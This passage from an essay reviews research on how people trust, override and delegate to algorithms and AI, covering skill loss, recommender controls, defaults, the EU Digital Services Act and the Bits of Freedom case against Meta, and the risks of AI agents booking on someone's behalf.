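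The reluctance is partly reasonable. The model performed visibly badly, earning less than $2 out of a possible $10, and people had only 15 cases to judge it by. In the first study, 29 of the 90 people who saw both sets of results did not see the model do better. But the rest did, and many still bet on themselves. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it in every study that tested this, while seeing their own larger errors mostly did not lower their confidence in themselves. They seem to have compared the model with perfection rather than with themselves.

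### A little control makes a model acceptable

The same three researchers looked for a way round the problem in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They asked 288 people to predict the maths scores of 20 school students, and told them that a statistical model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own, 32 percent chose the model. When they could change each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, 76 percent chose it.

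People were about as likely to use a model whether they could adjust its forecasts a little or a lot. In a later study with 816 people, 47 percent chose a model they could not adjust. The share was 71 percent when they could change its forecasts by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68 percent when they could change them by up to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce errors that average 17.5 percentiles, and people limited to 2 changed the forecasts by only 1.3 on average.

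More freedom sometimes made the results worse. In the airline passenger study, some participants could change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by as much as they liked. They accepted the model far more often than people who had to take it or leave it, but their forecasts were no more accurate overall. Those who used the model moved the forecasts they could change by about four places in a ranking of 50 states, nearly as much as the model's average error. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that limiting the size of the changes works better than limiting their number.

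That is useful advice if the model is good and serves the person's goal. The same finding could also help a company whose app is bad and doesn't serve that goal. People might accept the app more readily if it had a slider that barely changes anything, so a feeling of control is weak evidence that a person can correct errors.

### Preferring advice from an algorithm

People are not always suspicious of algorithms at first. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their estimate. Everyone received the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true because the advice was the average of earlier participants' guesses, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

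The researchers measured the weight people gave to advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 152 has moved 45 percent of the way toward the advice. That was the average when the advice came from "an algorithm", compared with 30 percent when it came from other people. The figures were 37 and 21 percent for predictions of how songs would rank in the charts, and 38 and 26 percent for predictions of how attractive and enjoyable one stranger would find another. When 119 researchers guessed the results of this last experiment, they expected on average that people would trust the human advice more.

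The participants still relied too little on the advice, however it was labelled. The man weighed 164 pounds, so people who adopted the advice entirely would have been almost exactly right. In the attraction task, though, they had little reason to trust the algorithm more, because software had failed to predict which speed daters would be attracted to each other.

The preference was weaker when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professionals who make forecasts regularly. These professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

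### What people pay to keep a choice

Some people reject a better decision-maker simply because they like to choose. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, tested this by asking fifty people to choose repeatedly between two coloured shapes, one of which would win them £10. The outcomes were random, so skill could not help and participants could expect to be right half the time. In the second part, they could hand each choice to a computer algorithm with a stated success rate and fee. Delegating to an algorithm that was right 80 percent of the time and charged £1 was worth about £7 per choice, compared with £5 for choosing alone.

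By design, delegating paid off in exactly half of the trials, but people delegated in only about 29 percent. They kept the choice in 47 percent of the trials where delegating would have paid off, and gave it away in only 5 percent of those where keeping it would have. The results were nearly identical when the task was to avoid losing £10. The cost was small, around 70 pence, and many participants seemed to know that they were giving up money. Overconfidence didn't explain the reluctance to delegate, because the researchers accounted for how accurate people believed they were.

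People also give up money to avoid relying on other people. In a 2014 experiment summarised in an encyclopedia entry on the *control premium*, participants could bet on themselves or on someone else answering a quiz question correctly. Given their beliefs about who would do better, they should have bet on themselves 56 percent of the time, but they did so 65 percent. The average participant gave up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to stay in control.

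Paying to make one's own choice is not always a mistake. A person who enjoys picking a film gets something that a better recommendation would not give her, and the money is hers. This argument is much weaker when someone else bears the consequences, as when a doctor overrules a reliable test because she likes to decide. The experiments used meaningless shapes and quiz questions, so they are weak evidence of how much people would pay to choose their own partner or career.

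### Why the experiments disagree

Logg and colleagues point out that their results conflict less with those of the 2015 studies than they seem to. In the control groups of those studies, where nobody had seen any errors, people chose the algorithm more often than the human.

| What people knew about the algorithm | What they chose between | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Only a description (Dietvorst, 2015) | the model or a human forecaster | chose the model more often |
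| Its actual errors (Dietvorst, 2015) | the model or a human forecaster | mostly chose the human |
| Its average error (Dietvorst, 2018) | the model or themselves | 32 to 47 percent chose the model |
| Nothing (Logg) | the same advice under two labels | gave the algorithm more weight |
| Its success rate and fee (Bobadilla-Suarez) | the algorithm or themselves | kept too many choices |

Feedback explains much of the difference. People seem to expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect, and they lose faith when they learn that it isn't. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites similar evidence that the preference for algorithms declines as their performance becomes more transparent. Other information can have the opposite effect. In surveys reported in *In Praise of Computation* (2025), people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithmic decision-maker. When they learned something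 about the algorithm, a significant number moved towards it, though a significant number did not change their preference.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) notes that people are more averse to algorithms for subjective or emotional tasks, because they think algorithms ignore what is special about each person. Earlier studies found that people preferred book, film and joke recommendations from friends to those from recommender systems. Logg's participants were happy to use an algorithm to predict a stranger's taste, but that is different from letting it choose for them.

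Pride and job security can give people another reason to override an algorithm at work. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that less skilled workers may overrule an algorithm even when following it would be more accurate, because following it would suggest that they have nothing to add.

None of these experiments shows that people generally trust algorithms too much or too little. Someone who follows an algorithm as often as its accuracy warrants can still do badly by following it when it is wrong.

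### Do people and AI do better together?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that measured how people, AI systems and the two together performed on the same task. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The override formula makes this result less surprising. Suppose a system is right on 86 of 100 cases and a person on 82. If she takes over 20 cases at random, the pair will be right on about 85, more than she would be alone but fewer than the system. To beat the system, she has to take over cases where she is more often right than it is. Suppose 80 of the cases are ordinary, and the system is right on 95 percent of them and the person on 85 percent. The other 20 are unusual, and the system is right on 50 percent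 of them and the person on 70 percent. If she takes over exactly those 20, the pair gets 76 + 14 = 90 right.

In the pooled experiments, combining a person with an AI helped when the person alone was better than the AI, and hurt when the AI alone was better. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. The results were worse for choosing between given options than for creating something, such as a text or an image. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so most of the systems were much weaker than those of 2026. A stronger system would be better than the person on more tasks, where the person's corrections would be more likely to do harm.

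### Deciding before seeing the answer

One remedy is to make people think before they see the system's suggestion. Zana Buçinca and two colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal with one lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. These participants accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, but they liked the designs less. The benefit went mostly to people who enjoy hard thinking.

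Making a judgment before seeing an algorithm's advice doesn't necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists who had to record a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This reduces both the harm from a bad system and the benefit of a good one.

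Writing down an answer first also lets a person keep score. If the system is right in 70 percent of its disagreements with her, it will be ahead after ten of them about 85 percent of the time. She needs to count only the disagreements, but she has to find out whose answer was right, which is easier with rain forecasts than with routes.

### Accepting whatever a chatbot answers

Chatbots make it easy to skip both the thinking and the scoring. In three experiments published in early 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave more than 1,300 people puzzles that have an intuitive but wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others wrongly.

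In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles, and they did so on more than half of them. In the first experiment, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without the assistant when it gave correct answers, and 15 points lower when it gave wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this effect "cognitive surrender", and it persisted when people were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback.

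Surrendering to the assistant can still help people. If they behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, they would gain on average as long as it was right on more than 37.5 percent (15/40) of the puzzles. With an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, they would be 21 points better off. But wrong answers read just as smoothly as right ones, so people do not know which cases to check.

These people behaved very differently from those who abandoned Dietvorst's model after a few mistakes. Feedback is again a likely reason, because Dietvorst's participants saw the correct answer after each case, whereas most chatbot users see only the chatbot's answer. Effort may also matter, since working out a puzzle is harder than guessing a percentile.

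It is unclear how common this is outside experiments. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" only for acting on an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. They find that studies of health, legal and financial advice mostly measure willingness or self-reported use, not what people did with the answers. They also warn that a person who formally approves every decision can become a rubber stamp if she lacks the time, information or incentive to object. The same applies to approving an AI agent's actions.

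### Solving fractions after the assistant is gone

Even someone who follows good advice every time may lose the ability to do without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three randomised trials with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first trial, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everybody worked on three more problems alone.

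People who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of these problems and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

That gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do fractions at all. This removed 43 of the 163 people without an assistant but only 6 of the 191 with one, since people with the assistant could pass by copying. The group without help therefore lost many of its weakest members. Liu and colleagues point this out and fixed it in the second trial by testing everyone beforehand.

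| Trial | Solved alone after using AI | Solved without ever using AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the corrected trial the gap in solved problems shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance. The gap was larger in the reading trial, which used the corrected design but had only 168 people.

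How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the corrected trial, the 61 percent who said they mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the 77 percent solved by people who never had an assistant. Those who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89 percent. However, participants chose whether and how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who didn't use it were presumably more able or more motivated, since not using it cannot have taught them fractions.

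The participants may not have lost any skill. Those who copied answers missed 11 or 12 rounds of practice that the others got, and the three test problems came straight afterwards. Nobody tested them the next day. They also earned nothing extra for correct answers, so they lost no money by giving up.

In a longer trial with similar results, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise maths, some of them with GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those without one, but 17 percent worse in a later exam when no one could use a chatbot. A version designed to give hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more and largely eliminated the harm in the exam.

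### Doctors and drivers

Beginners don't acquire a skill if they skip practice, and even experts may lose theirs. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

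This would mean that about six more patients in every hundred left with an undetected adenoma, but the study was observational. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second, so the doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier. The patients examined without AI may also have differed. If the doctors did get worse, they did so within months, which is quick for people with years of experience. They could have become less attentive rather than less knowledgeable, since a doctor used to seeing a box around every suspicious spot may search less actively without it.

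In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported that, among 50 drivers, those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their way without it. Three years later they retested 13 of the drivers, and those who had used GPS more in between had a steeper decline in spatial memory. Heavy users did not report a worse sense of direction to begin with, which makes it less likely that bad navigators just use GPS more. But thirteen people is a very small sample, and many other things about them could have changed in three years.

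Experiments show more clearly that people learn less about a place when a device guides them through it. Toru Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk through an unfamiliar area with a GPS device, with a paper map, or after being shown the route. The GPS users drew less accurate sketches of the routes than those who had been shown the way. The study tested what people learned about one neighbourhood, so it doesn't prove that their general sense of direction got worse.

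### Which losses matter

People often let skills lapse and rarely regret it. Few can still use a slide rule or remember their friends' phone numbers. A driver who makes 300 trips a year and saves two minutes on each by using a satnav gains ten hours. If the satnav fails twice a year and she loses half an hour each time because she has forgotten how to read a map, she still saves nine hours overall.

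Losing a skill matters more if a failure is dangerous or comes when there is no time to relearn. The driver can stop and ask for directions, but the patient will not find out for years that the doctor missed something. A hiker who relies on a phone in the mountains faces a risk more like the patient's, because the battery can die in bad weather.

Some skills also matter because others build on them. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though fractions look like something to leave to a calculator. Adults who stop doing fractions lose much less, since they have already learned what fractions were needed for. It is usually easier to regain a skill than to make up for never having learned it, so the same assistant can harm a child without harming the parent.

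Other skills are worth keeping only because a person enjoys them or sees them as part of who she is. Someone who likes finding her own way through an unfamiliar city loses something when she follows a navigation app, however much time it saves, and only she can judge how much.

The skill most directly relevant to control is noticing that an answer is wrong, which often takes less ability than producing the right one. For example, (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 = 5/16. A person who could not work that out, but who understands that multiplying two positive numbers below 1 gives a result below 1, would still reject an answer of 1.3.

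## Settings, self-imposed rules and legal rights that give users control

People who notice that an app serves them badly can change its settings, set rules for their own use, or rely on laws that require the company to offer an alternative. Researchers know a fair amount about the effects of settings and self-imposed rules, but much less about the effects of the laws, which are newer.

### Telling an app what to leave out

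When a user clicks "Not interested" on a video, the ranking software should lower the scores of that video and similar ones. The company decides how similar a video has to be, and users can only find out by watching what the app recommends next.

Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's feedback buttons in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Clicking it sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's group, or none in the control group. The researchers compared, across the groups, how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

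| Signal sent to YouTube | Share of unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Clicking "Not interested" on YouTube prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations. In an example Mozilla published, a volunteer removed a video telling a medical story about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending similar videos, including one about a man who played video games for 73 hours.

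According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to*, YouTube objected that the researchers had misunderstood the buttons, which apply to a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. The objection is fair, but it means people who wanted to get rid of a topic had no button for it.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, used automated accounts on simulated phones and found a much larger effect on TikTok. Each account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. Between 38 and 45 percent of the feed videos were on topic, compared with 1.5 to 8.5 percent for accounts that skipped everything. The researchers then copied the viewing history to new accounts, so that accounts with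 the same history could behave differently.

In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16 percent for accounts that skipped them and 4.75 percent for accounts that marked each one as "Not Interested". The last figure was not statistically different from the share for an account with no history.

Mozilla's YouTube volunteers had long viewing histories and clicked when they felt like it, whereas the TikTok accounts had a single interest and rejected every video on it, so the two studies don't show that TikTok responds better to its users than YouTube does. Few people are that persistent, and TikTok puts the "Not interested" button in the share menu or behind a long press. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), 21 people said they marked posts as "Not interested", but one did so less often after related posts kept appearing.

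Kaplan and colleagues also had some accounts go back to watching their old topic after 200 videos of rejecting it. They counted a relapse if an account then got significantly more videos on the topic than a twin account that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Runs in which "Not Interested" worked better than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
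| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

This is weaker evidence against TikTok than it seems, because an account that watches every cooking video again gives TikTok a reason to show more of them. The experiment had no accounts that first started watching the topic at that point, so it can't show whether TikTok was reviving an old interest or responding to a new one. Either would still be unwelcome to someone trying to stop gambling.

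### Topic sliders, resets and feeds from other people

Companies have since added controls for whole topics. In 2025 TikTok introduced "Manage Topics", a set of sliders with which users ask for more or less of subjects such as sport or travel. Instagram lets users reset their recommendations, and in December 2025 it began letting some users see and edit the topics its software had inferred for their short videos. These controls largely meet YouTube's objection, because users name the topics themselves. Kaplan and colleagues did not test them, but could use the same method to do so by copying an account, moving a slider on one copy and comparing the next 200 videos.

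A reset probably doesn't last long if the person's habits stay the same. In the TikTok experiment, 25 videos and a search were enough to start filling a new account's feed with one topic.

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets users replace its ranking. Anyone with the technical skill can write a feed, and others can pin it to their navigation bar. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's software, which returns a list of posts. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes one such feed, which shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows, newest first. This rule is simple enough to explain in a sentence. Until September 2025 the feed averaged 1,029 visitors a day and 1,614 a week, so most of a week's visitors came on several days. This suggests that they found it useful, though people who look for a feed about academic papers are not typical users.

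*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) covers 97,719 of these custom feeds. That shows how many people have made one, but not how many read them, because the researchers had to treat everyone who had "liked" a feed as a subscriber, and a person can like a feed and never open it again. A custom feed also moves the choice of ranking rule from the company to a stranger. The user can drop the stranger's feed at any time, whereas on most other platforms she can't escape the company's ranking without leaving.

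### Why the default usually wins

A default is the option people get if they do nothing. Some of the best figures on its power come from TikTok's internal documents, which became public in American lawsuits over harm to minors. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, give the share of users who had each of three tools between January 2024 and January 2025:

| Tool | Starting position | Share of users who had it |
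|---|---|---|
| Reminder of a daily time limit | on | 77–91% |
| Reminder to take a break | off | about 1.5% |
| Reminder to go to sleep | off | 0.7–1.8% |

If the first figure is the share of people who left the reminder on, between 9 and 23 percent switched it off. Hardly anyone switched the other two on. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings. According to other internal figures, 37 percent of users knew about the time-management tools, and between 20 and 59 percent wanted more of them. Lack of awareness therefore explains only part of the difference. If these figures describe the same people, about one in 25 of those who knew about the tools had turned on the break reminder.

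Plaintiffs chose most of the documents, many are undated, and the companies say they have not yet been able to present their own evidence in full. But the gap between 1.5 and 77 percent is too large for a careful selection of documents to explain easily.

Effort is one reason for the gap. Suppose changing a setting takes a woman three minutes and then saves her one minute a day. She gains from the fourth day on, but each evening, waiting until tomorrow loses her only one minute. If she waits every evening for a year, she loses about six hours. People may also take the default as a recommendation. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 experiments on defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research, though effects varied widely between studies.

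People can leave a reminder on and still ignore it. TikTok's leaders approved the screen-time tools on condition that they cut use by no more than about 5 percent, according to Chapman and Steinberg. The most active tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than 242 minutes a day on the app, so a 5 percent cut would be about 12 minutes. The court papers give different figures for the tools' effect. An expert report cites a reduction of about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, while a Kentucky complaint that NPR read in 2024 describes a test in which average use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107. The figures may come from different versions of the tools or different groups of users.

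### Limits, pauses and hidden icons

People can also make rules for themselves, such as no videos after ten o'clock. The man with the video app, who wanted one 10-point clip and lost a point with each extra one, got −9 points from an average visit when he had a 95 percent chance of watching another after each clip. If he sets a limit that closes the app after five clips, his average visit has 4.5 clips and is worth 6.5 points, although the ranking is as tempting as before. Even if he overrides the limit half of the times he reaches it and wants to continue, for five more clips each time, the average visit is worth 3.6 points.

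Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested limits of this kind in *Digital Addiction* (2022). In 2020 about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. Some of them could also use it to set daily time limits for individual apps, though they were not paid to do so. Changes to the limits took effect only the next day, so people chose their limits before they were tempted. Over 12 weeks, people with this option spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16 percent less) on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

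The researchers also paid some participants to use the same apps less for about three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes lower than in the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes lower over the three weeks after that. Habits therefore explain part of the use, and using the apps less weakens them for a while. Using an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, so it is less reliable than the 22-minute finding. The participants had agreed to have their phone use recorded, so they may have cared about it more than most people do.

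The app *one sec* puts a pause screen in front of other apps. When someone taps Instagram, she has to wait a few seconds and breathe. The screen then shows how often she has recently tried to open the app and asks whether she still wants to. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) followed 280 users for six weeks. After seeing the screen, people gave up on 36 percent of their attempts to open an app. By the sixth week, they also made 37 percent fewer attempts than in the first. The researchers estimated that openings fell by 57 percent overall.

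The study had no control group, and Riedel developed the app. People tend to install such an app when their phone use bothers them most, so some might have cut down anyway. The 36 percent is harder to dismiss because it counts people who tapped an icon and then changed their minds. In a separate experiment with 500 people, the researchers tested each part of the screen individually. The option to turn back helped most and the delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to think did not.

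TikTok's own break reminders did little. Chapman and Steinberg cite an internal study in which 91 percent of users watched less than five seconds of the video suggesting a break. This may be because the video appears in a feed people are already scrolling through, where a swipe takes them to the next one. The pause screen comes before the first video, when stopping is easier.

Moving apps off the home screen is a milder version of the same idea, since it adds a step to every visit. Jay Olson and colleagues (2022) included it in a list of ten changes people could make, along with turning off most notifications and keeping the phone out of the bedroom. In a randomised trial with 70 people, those who received the list reported less problematic phone use than those who only monitored their screen time, and the improvement lasted at least six weeks. Because people combined several changes, it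 is unclear how much hiding the icons contributed.

### Steering people or teaching them

A government that wants people to spend less time on their phones could change the default settings or teach people to change the settings themselves. The first approach is a *nudge*, which alters how options are presented without forbidding any of them or changing their price. The second is a *boost*, which improves a skill that people can then use without further help. In his interview with Behavioral Scientist, Gigerenzer favors boosting and says he wants "freedom of informed choice", meaning that people understand the options open to them.

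The best argument for nudging is that some default is unavoidable. A feed has to open on some setting, and most people will keep it. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its pension plan unless they objected. Participation rose from 37 percent to 86 percent among comparable employees. No personal finance course has had nearly as large an effect. Hortal-Sánchez adds that nudges work because they fit the shortcuts people already use. Gigerenzer himself counts sticking with the default as a useful heuristic, because it is often sensible to assume that someone has thought the matter through.

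People who stick with a default depend on the judgment of whoever set it, and this is the strongest argument for boosting. In the company Madrian and Shea studied, most of the automatically enrolled employees kept the low contribution and cautious fund that the company had chosen, including some who would have saved more if left to themselves. Social media companies also set defaults, and they earn money from them. A person who understands how a feed works can use that knowledge on other apps, while a nudge stops working when the company redesigns the screen.

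Skills can last if people learn them in the right form. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) taught students to judge probabilities by counting cases, as with the 45 true and 95 false divorce warnings earlier, instead of using a formula. The training took less than two hours, and its effect held up better over the following weeks than the effect of teaching the formula. But students who volunteer for a lesson are willing learners, and the result doesn't show that similar lessons would change how people use their phones late at night.

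The evidence for nudges in general is also weaker than the pension example suggests. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared nudges in academic journals with those that two large American "nudge units" tested on 23 million people. The published trials raised participation by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the units' trials by 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attribute most of the difference to journals' preference for striking results. Hardly any of the units' trials changed a default, though, so the result applies more to reminders and reworded letters than to defaults.

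Defaults work best when most people want the same thing and whoever sets the default has no reason to want something else. Both conditions roughly hold for pensions but rarely for feeds. Where people's goals differ, any default will be wrong for many of them, and they need to know how to change it. The pause screen combines the two approaches, because a person who installs it is nudging herself. She has to know her weak moments well enough to choose the right app, but after that she doesn't need willpower every time.

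### What the Digital Services Act requires of a feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users rights over recommendations. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in their rankings and why. If a platform offers several rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily from the place where they see the feed. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one ranking that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated analysis of a person's data to predict their interests or behaviour.

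These rights are limited. A company can satisfy Article 27 by saying that it considers how likely a user is to reply to a post, without revealing how much weight it gives that likelihood. A feed without profiling need not be in time order and could instead list the most popular posts in the country.

Article 38 may extend to advertising, since software also selects the ads. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) interprets it as requiring very large platforms to always let users turn off ads based on profiling. Under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, Meta has already committed to a similar choice, letting EU users of Facebook and Instagram share less data and see ads that are less personalised, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025).

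### Bits of Freedom against Meta

Facebook and Instagram already offered a feed without profiling, but users had trouble finding and keeping it. Meta hid it behind a logo, according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. The apps also went back to the profiled feed each time people reopened them, so someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to choose the other feed 3,650 times a year.

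According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom and other organisations complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025. Bits of Freedom then sued Meta in Amsterdam. On 2 October 2025, a few weeks before a national election, the District Court ruled that Meta was violating Articles 27 and 38. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026), the judges reasoned that moving to another part of the app does not mean a person has decided to go back to profiling. They also held that having to choose repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue".

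The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to find for Dutch users, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta argued that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should apply only until the election. Fabbri points out that the two arguments together would have meant no change. Judges later suspended the order until the end of the year, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling.

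Meta appealed but withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would contest that finding in separate proceedings, so the appeal mostly concerned urgency and the penalty. *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2026) upheld the order on 10 March and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million, because Meta could have reached the old maximum in 50 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so it takes in €10 million roughly every half hour.

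The judges also rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that the small arrow next to "For You" did not make the alternative easy enough to find on iPhones. They considered the arrow a common symbol for a menu. They did not rule on the loss of features, because the group had not based a claim on it.

Checking whether Meta obeyed the court order took months. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes how staff running the tests couldn't tell whether a different screen was a bug, one of Meta's routine experiments or a breach of the order. About 4 percent of users still had the old version until at least mid-March. In August, Bits of Freedom concluded that Meta seemed to comply. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will examine whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, Dutch users may get the old design back. Users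 in other EU countries have the same rights under the DSA, but the order doesn't cover them.

### Enforcement and use of the new rights

The European Commission, which is mainly responsible for enforcing the DSA against very large platforms, has not explained in detail what an easily accessible choice looks like. Its enforcement in 2026 has focused on addictive design, with preliminary findings against TikTok in February and Meta in July. It provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed how highly personalised recommendations encourage people to keep scrolling. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission decides whether to fine them. Its first DSA fine, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned paid verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data rather than feeds.

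Nobody outside the companies knows how many people use a feed without profiling. Fabbri leaves open whether users will use their new control, and in August 2025 the Commission was looking for contractors to help it study how often people change such settings. TikTok reported that about 2.6 million people in the EU had filtered out keywords or hashtags by March 2025, less than 2 percent of its users there. By contrast, about a quarter of Gauthier's participants on X were already using the time-ordered feed, but they were active users who had agreed to take part in a study.

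The right would be useful even if few people used it, because it lets people compare the two feeds. A person who suspects that the ranking makes her angry can try the other feed for a week, even if she then goes back.

### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal consequences or affects them in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. The order of a feed or a film recommendation would almost never qualify. There are exceptions, for example if the person has explicitly agreed or the decision is necessary for a contract. Even then, people can usually give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human look at their case.

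Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on what counts as a decision by software alone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Earlier that year, a court in Amsterdam heard the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that in several of them human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A company therefore can't avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee approve what the software decides.

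A human review doesn't guarantee a better decision, because a loan officer who overrules a good credit score on a hunch will tend to make a worse one. The right to a review is most useful to someone whose circumstances the software couldn't take into account, such as an applicant who missed payments while in hospital and has since returned to work. To use that right, she first has to learn that software turned her down.

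## Handing whole tasks to AI agents

A feed determines what a person sees, and a credit score can affect what she gets. An AI agent also acts in her name, by filling in forms, sending messages and spending her money. By the time she learns of a mistake, an airline or a shop may already be holding her to it.

### One flight, from instruction to payment

Suppose a woman tells an agent to book her a cheap flight to Lisbon for her cousin's wedding. The agent has her card details and can read and send her email. It can lose sight of what she wants at four points:

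1. *The instruction is vague.* The cheapest ticket costs €90, but the plane leaves at 6.10 in the morning, before the first train. With €45 for a suitcase and €60 for a taxi, the trip costs €195. A 10.30 flight costs €130 including the suitcase, and she could take the train for €5. An agent that buys the €90 ticket has done what she said.
2. *The shortlist is narrow.* The agent finds 60 flights and compares five of them closely. If the 10.30 flight isn't among the five, she never learns that it exists.
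3. *The purchase is wrong.* The cousin's email gives the date as 7/6, and the agent books for 6 July instead of 7 June.
4. *The step is final.* The ticket is non-refundable, and the agent has already emailed the cousin her arrival time.

She could make the same mistakes herself. But before paying she would see the departure time, the luggage rules and the date, and each would give her a chance to notice an error.

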